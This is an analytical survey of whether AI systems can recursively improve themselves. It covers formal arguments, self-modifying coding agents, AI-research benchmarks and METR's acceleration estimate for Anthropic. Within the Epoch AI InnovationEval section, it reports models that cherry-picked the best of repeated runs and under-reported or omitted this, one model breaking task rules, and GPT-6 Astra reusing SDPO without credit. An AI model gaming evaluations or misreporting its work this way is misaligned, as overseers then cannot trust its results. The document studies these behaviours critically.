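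### McDermott's extendible methods

A formal definition of self-improvement can be so strict that nothing can satisfy it. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that people will create AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Drew McDermott defined this idea precisely and argued that no such method exists if P differs from NP.

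P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. For example, a computer can easily check whether a proposed route through 1,000 cities is shorter than some limit, but there may be no quick way to find such a route. Finding one is an NP-complete problem, which means it is among the hardest in NP. A fast method that solved every case of any NP-complete problem would lead to fast methods for everything in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

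McDermott's definition requires each round of improvement to produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with the size increasing each round. Anyone could then solve a problem of any size by running enough rounds and using the resulting program, and P would equal NP.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon reply in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that they also expect P and NP to differ, but that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a fast way to solve every NP-complete problem. It requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, who have no such method either. A program could far surpass human planners by finding good routes in most cases, even if it sometimes missed the shortest one.

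Chalmers adds that extendibility matters only for getting from human-level AI to something slightly better, so a small, finite amount is enough. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods instead of extending the old one. Both replies succeed against McDermott's theorem, but whether the improvements would continue still depends on the proportionality thesis.

### A search with the answers supplied

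Definitions can also make self-improvement look easier than it is. Wenyi Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, models a system as a search through a finite set of programs. Each program proposes other programs with fixed probabilities. If the proposal has a better score than the current program, it takes over and makes the next proposal. A program's score is the expected number of steps it takes to reach the best program in the set, so lower is better. In his example, with the programs renamed A to D:

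| Program | What it proposes | Expected steps to A |
|---|---|---|
| A (the best) | Search is over | 0 |
| B | A 75% of the time, C 25% | 1.33 |
| C | Each program 25% of the time | 2.67 |
| D | B 58% of the time, itself 42% | 3.06 |

D can never propose A, but it gets a reasonable score because it soon leads to B. The score therefore measures what a program leads to, so it is closer to measuring creating capacity than a score for solving puzzles or answering questions.

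Wang tested the idea on randomly generated sets of up to about a million programs. The expected number of steps rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. In all 100 runs on one of the largest sets, the search reached the best program.

However, the system doesn't have to calculate the scores itself. Wang acknowledges that calculating them in advance takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The result shows that self-improvement can be very efficient with a perfect evaluator, but not how a system could obtain one. The programs are also just lists of probabilities, so the model can't show whether a program that is good at other tasks would propose better successors. Since the set of programs is finite and already contains the best one, improvement has to end once the system reaches it.

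### Is there an introspection threshold?

The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a similar threshold for AI in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it can introspect, which they define as simulating its own code.

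One such model is a program that contains a complete description of itself. It simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version, which then does the same. If the evaluator is a proof checker and a proof searcher suggests the changes, the program makes the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem therefore applies to it, and still depends on the axioms.

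Zhang and colleagues also prove that this program can eventually turn into any other program. The proof doesn't show that the program improves, because it assumes an evaluator that accepts every change, good or bad. The theorem matters for safety because a program that can rewrite all its code can also delete any safety rule in that code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule that must never change has to be enforced from outside, for example by hardware or an institution.

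Zhang and colleagues' main argument for a threshold is a theorem about systems that can deliberately rewrite any part of themselves. Such a system must contain a complete description of itself if it works out its own changes and nothing outside it supplies its code. The second condition excludes many practical cases. For example, a coding agent can read its own files, so it doesn't need to contain a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an agent depends on outside support and isn't fully autonomous.

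That reply makes the result depend on where the system ends. If the computer's file system is part of the "self", the agent already has its description. If it isn't, the agent falls below the threshold but may improve just as quickly. An agent can also improve a lot without being able to change everything about itself. For example, it could train a better successor from scratch without changing its own weights or having a description of how they work. The theorem therefore supports a threshold for complete, self-contained modification, but the conjecture that sustained self-improvement needs introspection remains open.

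### Can a system certify its own improvement?

Rice's theorem is the usual source of impossibility results about self-certification. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to the property of performing above a chosen level, and conclude that no evaluator can correctly judge every proposed improvement. Majumdar's result that no program can correctly identify every AGI rests on the same theorem.

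These results don't follow from an agent's complexity alone. If the list of tasks is finite and the agent has a time limit on each, an evaluator could in principle run it on all of them and calculate its score. Majumdar's own definition of AGI includes a resource budget, so his conclusion can't hold for every choice of tasks. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about the Gödel machine, which has to deal only with the limited number of events in its lifetime, whereas Rice's theorem concerns behaviour over infinitely many cases. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in the same way, by having their program evaluate only a limited number of simulated steps, but a change that looks good within that limit can cause harm later. Rice's theorem also allows an evaluator to be right about particular programs, which is all that a Gödel machine needs.

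Majumdar also proves a result more relevant to practice, that no finite number of tests can settle whether an agent is an AGI for every possible mix of tasks. Suppose an agent must succeed on 99 per cent of tasks to qualify, and actually fails on 2 per cent. An evaluator who tries 100 tasks at random has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With 500 tasks the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000. More testing therefore largely solves the problem for any particular mix of tasks, but it doesn't help if the tests leave out the tasks on which the agent fails. This is a serious risk for a self-improving system, because each new version may take on work that the previous one couldn't do and that nobody included in the tests.

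## Does a high score show that a system can build better systems?

A company that tests models to pick its next one learns how well each model does on the test. Whether a model could help build a better one depends on its creating capacity, Chalmers's measure of how good a system it can build. A system can score very well and have no creating capacity, or have creating capacity that adds nothing to what people can already do.

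### Three gaps between a score and a better system

A high score may reflect a skill that has nothing to do with building AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, and its AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but neither can write software. Making AlphaFold's predictions more accurate would bring it no closer to designing its own successor. AlphaGo Zero became stronger by playing against itself, but it used a training procedure that people had written and that it could not change.

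Even a relevant skill such as coding may not carry over to redesigning oneself. An agent has to be able to code to change its scaffold, because the scaffold is a program. But coding benchmarks usually specify what is wrong with a piece of software and test only the repair. An agent that redesigns itself also has to find its own flaws and decide which of many possible changes is worth making. Some programmers who are excellent at fixing reported bugs are poor at deciding what to build next.

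A system can also improve itself without advancing the state of the art. For example, an agent might raise its score from 20 to 50 per cent by adding features that other agents already have, while the best agents score 70 per cent. Copying known methods can't sustain an intelligence explosion, because that requires systems that go beyond the best that people have made.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

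Coding agents are the natural place to test whether a relevant skill carries over. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, define self-improvement as a coding task in which an agent modifies its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes itself, while theirs makes the change and tests the result. The language model stays fixed, and only the scaffold changes:

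1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have better odds, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a child.
4. The child takes a coding benchmark, starting with 10 tasks and going on to more if it does well.
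5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

One experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. The best agent scored higher, at 38 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, so some of its apparent progress on them was luck or a good fit to those particular tasks.

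Zhang and colleagues treat these gains as gains in the capacity to improve. They explicitly assume that a better score on coding benchmarks indicates that an agent is better at coding, and therefore better at modifying its own code. This assumption gets some support from a control experiment in which the original agent wrote every modification, so no improvement could help with the next one. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, and the full system finished ahead. If the improved agents had been no better at modifying code than the original, the control should have done just as well.

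The control shows that some of the gain carries over on average, but an agent's score could still be a poor guide to how much it will improve. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always built on its highest scorer would not have built on either.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an agent's score predicts the success of its descendants. The paper calls an agent and all its descendants a "clade", a term borrowed from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Suppose agent A scores 50 per cent and its best descendant will reach 52, while agent B scores 45 and its best descendant will reach 60. B has the higher metaproductivity even though A is the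 better coder.

Metaproductivity is close to Chalmers's creating capacity, but it covers every later generation instead of only the next system. It depends on the search as well as the agent, so the same agent will usually have a higher metaproductivity with a hundred modifications left in the budget than with ten.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew every agent's true metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent's score matters. Since nobody knows the true values, their system estimates an agent's metaproductivity from the share of all tests passed by its clade, which is the agent and its descendants. If the clade has passed 120 of 200 tests, the estimate is 0.6. The system usually modifies agents with high estimates.

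To test the link, they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, a similar system called the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), and their own Huxley machine. After each search, they recorded the best score among each agent's descendants and calculated how closely that score matched the number the system had used to choose which agents to modify. That number came from the agent's own benchmark performance in the Darwin machine and SICA, and was the clade estimate in the Huxley machine. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated the clade estimate without the agent's own results or the branch containing its best descendant.

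The table gives the correlations for 60 SWE-bench tasks and for Polyglot. The weighted columns give more weight to agents whose numbers are based on more tests.

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin (own score) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA (own score) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Huxley (clade estimate) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

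Squaring the weighted correlations shows that an agent's own score accounts for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in its descendants' best scores. The clade estimate accounts for 61 per cent on SWE-bench and 39 per cent on Polyglot. A high coding score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will lead to better agents.

The better guide made less difference to the final results. Both machines started from the same agent, which solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (40 per cent). The Huxley machine reached 34 tasks (56.7 per cent) and the Darwin machine 32 (53.3 per cent). But the Huxley machine used less than half as much computer time, partly because it could test some agents while modifying others.

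### How far to trust the correlations

Part of the weakness comes from measurement error. On 60 tasks, an agent with an even chance of solving each one would typically score between about 44 and 56 per cent. Such luck lowers correlations, so the true link between coding and self-improvement could be stronger than the table shows. The clade estimate pools the results of many agents, so luck affects it less, which may explain some of its lead.

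Another bias works in the opposite direction, because these systems modify high scorers more often, giving them more descendants and more chances of producing a good one. High scores would then correlate with descendants' success even if high scorers were no better than other agents at modifying themselves. Each correlation also comes from a different search, so the three were measured on different agents.

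A larger problem is that descendants are scored on the same benchmark as their ancestors. If a line of agents became better at SWE-bench tasks and nothing else, its metaproductivity would still rise. Since all three systems leave the model unchanged, the correlations also can't show whether an agent that codes well would be good at training a better model.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, found that the choice of benchmark can matter a great deal. They ran the Darwin and Huxley machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and then tested the resulting agents on two other benchmarks. They also tested a system of their own, ELITE, which uses no task scores while it improves itself. These are the average success rates from three runs of each system with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

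| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin and Huxley machines gained 27 and 28 points on the benchmark that guided them and almost nothing on the others. An ancestor of those agents would have had very high metaproductivity, although its descendants were hardly any better at coding in general. In a single run with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Huxley machine's gains partly carried over: 15 points on SWE-bench Pro, 6 on Verified and 8 on Polyglot.

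In the original Darwin experiment, gains carried over well from one benchmark to another. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. That starting agent was much weaker than those in the newer study, so it may have had more faults that hurt performance across benchmarks.

The clade estimate also can't help with a new agent, which has no descendants or test results. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to predict the value of an edit before running it, using the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the edit's text. Their predicted ranking of edits correlated only weakly with the measured one (0.18 to 0.34).

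They also compared ways of choosing what to modify by testing the final agents on tasks that the search hadn't used. Across two models and two benchmarks, Huxley-style selection beat selection by the parent's score alone every time, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. Within the same testing budget, however, the Huxley-style search tried at least 144 new agents, while the other tried 24 after spending most of its tests on fitting the prediction formula. The higher scores could therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from lineages being a better guide.

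### What the newer agents improve

ELITE replaces test scores with a comparison of code. In each round the agent proposes seven improvements and writes each into a separate copy of its own program. It then compares the seven versions, decides which features would work together and combines them in one new agent. The only automatic checks are that the program runs and still has its basic functions. Without those checks, the average score on the three benchmarks fell to 52 per cent, about 11 points below the starting agent's.

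This is a better test of redesigning oneself than a coding benchmark, because the agent has to judge the changes without being told which ones worked. The agent's success suggests that coding agents have some of this judgement. There is less evidence that the judgement improves. In one run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first successful update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60 to 81.7 per cent, and the next four added only 5 points in total. This looks more like fixing the obvious faults first than like gains that build on one another. The agent wasn't necessarily getting worse at improving itself, though, because the remaining tasks may have been harder.

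*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest rise. Earlier systems showed an agent one failed attempt and asked it to fix the cause. This system also lets the agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its own attempt with one by an agent from another lineage. If an agent fails two unrelated tasks in the same way, the fault is probably in the agent and not in either task. The score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent with the same small model throughout. The finished scaffold scored 96.9 per cent when moved to a stronger model.

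Benchmark scores can rise like that without recursion, that is, without agents getting better at improving themselves. Liu and colleagues explain their method's advantage with a simplified model in which an agent is a list of design choices, some of them wrong. Once an agent has identified a wrong choice, its chance of correcting that choice doesn't depend on how good the agent has become. Agents in this model can therefore get steadily better at the tasks while their skill at correcting wrong choices stays constant.

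Some definitions of recursive self-improvement don't require each version of a system to be better at self-modification than the last. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the new version both for its tasks and for making further changes. All of these coding agents qualify under that definition. The paper also describes Hyperagents, a system in which one agent does the tasks, another proposes improvements, and both can be modified by the system. Separating the two makes sense outside programming, since there is no reason to expect an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers to also get better at rewriting code.

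The test can also limit how far an agent gets. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, found that searches with a fixed evaluator stalled once all the candidates looked about equally good. In their system, the evaluators are agents that evolve too. At set points, new evaluators compete with the current one on examples with known answers. If a challenger is clearly more accurate, it replaces the current evaluator, and the system discards the old evaluator's scores. With this method, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the scientific papers that the agents wrote, against 21.8 per cent with a fixed evaluator.

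When the system worked on code, nine in ten of the edits it accepted changed parts that the coder and the evaluator shared. This is modest evidence that one improvement can help with both doing a task and judging it, which a self-improving system needs. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured each edit's effect on both coding and evaluation. The known answers are another limitation, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, because a new evaluator can be validated only on what those answers measure.

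### Catching up with human designers

Most of these agents have matched human designs without clearly surpassing them. The Darwin machine's best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent with verified results, but worse than the best closed ones. Several of its new features, such as trying a task more than once and picking the best attempt, resembled techniques that human designers already used.

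Wang and colleagues compared one of their agents with SWE-agent, the leading human-designed system on the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. On the 207 tasks that hadn't appeared in the search, their agent solved 40.1 per cent and SWE-agent solved 39.6 per cent, a difference of one task. When both used a stronger model, SWE-agent was one task ahead. Matching SWE-agent is an achievement, because the Huxley machine's starting agent had solved only 34.8 per cent, but it doesn't show that automatic design has surpassed human design.

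The Red Queen machine had a similar result in mathematics. Its best proof-writing agent scored higher on average than a hand-built prover but wrote fewer complete proofs (48 per cent against 55). The Mendel machine offers stronger evidence of an advance because its small model outscored GPT-5 on Polyglot, although GPT-5 was about a year old by then.

All these agents also depend on a language model that people trained. Zhang and colleagues did not have an agent rewrite its own training code, which they leave to future work. Inventing a better way to train models would be a clearer advance in the state of the art. When Epoch AI gave models that task, the models fell far short of a recent human method.

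### From mathematics to AI research

In 2026, AI produced mathematical results that no one had found before, which shows that it can advance the state of the art in at least one field. The mathematician Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years earlier, AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers. By 2025 they could earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and now they resolve major open questions by themselves.

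In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that AI will make similar progress in AI research to the progress it has made in mathematics. Patel points to hundreds of important results, including the solution in 88 hours of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

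Whether a high score shows that a system can build better systems depends on what kind of work AI research is. Current systems do best on well-defined problems with checkable answers, where they can keep trying for a very long time and combine ideas from many fields. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or discover new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than many solved problems. AI companies mainly want methods that produce better models, whether or not anyone understands why they work.

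Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Its main component, attention, was already in use. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier by combining what they knew, and this is the kind of discovery that AI is now good at. The example is good evidence that AI could speed up research without deep originality, but weaker evidence that the faster pace would last, because overlooked combinations of known ideas may run out.

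Checking a result is also much easier in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof conclusively. To test a new training method, researchers have to train models with it, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the sceptic's view that, with a fixed stock of computers, progress will slow as each new idea takes more experiments. The successes in mathematics are little evidence against this view, because finding a proof doesn't require training a new model for every attempt.

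Another objection is that AI research doesn't come with well-defined problems. Cindy Wu wrote that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures already exist, including pretraining loss on text the model hasn't seen, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

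These measures are easy to state, but Wu's objection still applies. Much of the improvement between GPT-4o and o3 did not show up in loss. GPT-6 has almost mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but Patel says it can't do a video editor's job. Someone who had used those games to measure general ability would now need another measure, and choosing it is the work Wu describes.

Patel has a better answer to the worry that an AI researcher would need to be good at everything, which is that improvements in training methods tend to help with many tasks at once. GPT-6 is still narrow, but it does almost everything better than GPT-3. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. This supports Chalmers's point that a good designer can build systems with abilities the designer lacks, which would make an AI researcher's low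 scores on other tasks largely irrelevant. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 doesn't show that a system that is excellent at mathematics will also be excellent at AI research, since people did most of the research behind it.

A study that Patel commissioned compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Patel concludes that this work needs the skills of a machine-learning researcher rather than knowledge of every subject in the data. Filtering methods are also easy to compare, at least on small models, so this part of AI research does resemble the mathematics that AI already does well.

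Researchers who accept that AI is advancing quickly still disagree about how soon it will lead to full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent and Erdil at about 20. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and use robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

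## Can the ability to advance AI research be measured directly?

Instead of inferring research ability from games, mathematics or coding, evaluators can give a system some AI research and see what it produces. The result depends heavily on five choices:

- **The goal.** An agent can work towards a number, such as the shortest time needed to train a model, or on an open question, where it also has to decide what would count as an answer.
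- **The human comparison.** The agent might compete with a person who has the same eight hours, or with a published method that took a team months.
- **The budget.** An agent that can afford a thousand experiments may find by trial and error what another would have to work out.
- **Prior knowledge.** If a model met the answer during training, a good result shows only that it can remember and apply it.
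- **The judge of novelty.** A program can measure whether a method works, but it usually takes an expert to tell whether the method is new.

Two early benchmarks avoided the hardest of these choices, how to judge novelty, because they don't require agents to discover anything. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven research engineering tasks with numerical scores, and compares agents with human experts who had eight hours per task. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch.

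Many tests of this kind have since become too easy for models. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, describes SWE-bench as effectively saturated at Mythos Preview's score of 93.9 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

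One response is to make the tasks much bigger. In a sample task from the OpenRSI Index, a new benchmark, an agent gets more than 18,000 hours on a high-end AI chip to improve on a human recipe for training language models. An agent that beat the recipe would have outdone the people who wrote it. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent could choose a worthwhile goal for itself, because the benchmark's designers choose the goal and supply a fixed evaluator.

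### Rediscovering a human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results from InnovationEval, a test Epoch AI built around a human discovery that the tested models had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. They had to think of a new technique, program it, test it and decide when to stop.

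On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If luck typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average, even though the method is no better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. For now, people can catch this by checking the work. A system that chose its own successors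 based on such write-ups would soon be building on lucky results instead of real improvements.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, companies released newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so having the right idea was not enough to reproduce it.

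This is good evidence that the models couldn't reliably make such a discovery by themselves, but weaker evidence of how far they are behind people. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and many researchers who tried to beat a strong method with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail. A fairer comparison would give people the same task and budget. The test also uses only one discovery, and evaluators can use each discovery only until new models train on it.

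### Answering an open question

A test can avoid the problem of prior knowledge by using unpublished research. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues ran such a test in July 2026, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises the results. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers set out the papers' main questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The agents did the engineering and wrote up their findings. The researchers reviewed the two write-ups as they would any other paper and rejected both.

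Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both agents stopped with more than half their budget for model use unspent. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments.

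The original authors were unusually well qualified to judge the answers, having spent months on the questions. But they knew the papers came from AI, and they might have preferred their own approach to an equally good alternative. The sample is also very small. Kirgis and Kapoor's group is known for its scepticism about rapid self-improvement, and it tried to limit this bias by recruiting collaborators who disagreed. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the coauthors also recorded their predictions before the agents started.

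Some of the failures may come from the scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a reader of the summary pointed out that tracking a budget or deciding when work is good enough depends partly on it. The two rejections therefore show what particular combinations of model and scaffold could do. A better scaffold might fix the unspent budgets more easily than the poor judgement.

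Using AI reviewers would make larger studies much cheaper. However, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tests agents on whole projects from idea to finished paper, finds that its automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own. Reviewers who also examined the work behind the papers found three more kinds of failure. The study also concludes that the agents aren't limited by computing power, which fits with the unspent budgets.

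### Faster progress at Anthropic

Tests of unaided agents can't show how much AI helps the people who use it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies a whole company instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

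The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

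Unreleased models are an important part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, without a lasting change in its rate.

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

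Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed evidence. It adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Anthropic's scores are rising faster much better than it supports the claim that AI is the main cause.

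### How research can speed up without full automation

METR's estimate is consistent with the failures of the unaided agents. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 60 for programming, 20 for waiting for experiments and 20 for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, so research goes more than twice as fast even though AI contributes nothing to the other 40 days. Even if AI made the programming instant, the project would still take 40 days, and any further speedup would require AI to help with the rest of the work.

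It is hard to tell how much faster individual researchers have become. Anthropic says that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in their productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about the new code is doubtful, because code that takes almost no effort to write is likely to be longer and include more that nobody needs.

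An experiment can measure how much AI helps research without relying on code counts. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one well-defined task, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI. Still, the same design could measure how AI's help changes with each new model.

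In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that doubling a company's overall progress takes a far larger increase in research labour, because progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each used to double once a year, giving two doublings. For progress to reach four doublings a year while computing power still provides one, algorithms must provide three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates that the real figure is about two to three times.

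Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, so that progress depends on their geometric mean, labour has to increase by the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

By this measure, AI is as useful as letting researchers do everything ten times faster, from programming to meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. When Anthropic reported a fourfold figure for an earlier model, the paper found even that very unlikely. A tenfold figure would mean that the tasks AI can't speed up had taken at most a tenth of researchers' time. Programming alone is unlikely to have taken the rest, so either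 AI now helps with much of the judgement too, or the estimate is too high.

The staff reports are inconclusive, since METR found in earlier research that people answer such surveys poorly. But if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the most severe version of the compute bottleneck looks less likely. Under a harmonic mean with equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double the rate of algorithmic progress, and a doubling is the bottom of Cotra's range. This inference would fail if AI had also made experiments need much less compute.

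### Carrying out research and choosing its direction

The AI researchers David Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected AI to automate engineering sooner than the generation of ideas. Many people still divide research this way. Chen and colleagues describe current systems as far advanced in carrying out research but held back in setting its direction. They split direction-setting into checking whether a line of work has succeeded and choosing what deserves evaluation. Better evaluators could help with the first problem but not the second. For example, a test suite can show that a program runs faster, but not that speed was the right thing to work on.

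The recent studies suggest that dividing research into ideas and engineering leaves out a third skill, working out why a result is poor. The idea may be bad, or the problem may only be in the data, the settings or the code. The agents seem to have done worst at telling these apart. Those in the open-ended study had ideas that impressed experts, and Fable 5.1 had an idea that was known to work, but in both cases the agents gave up after weak early results.

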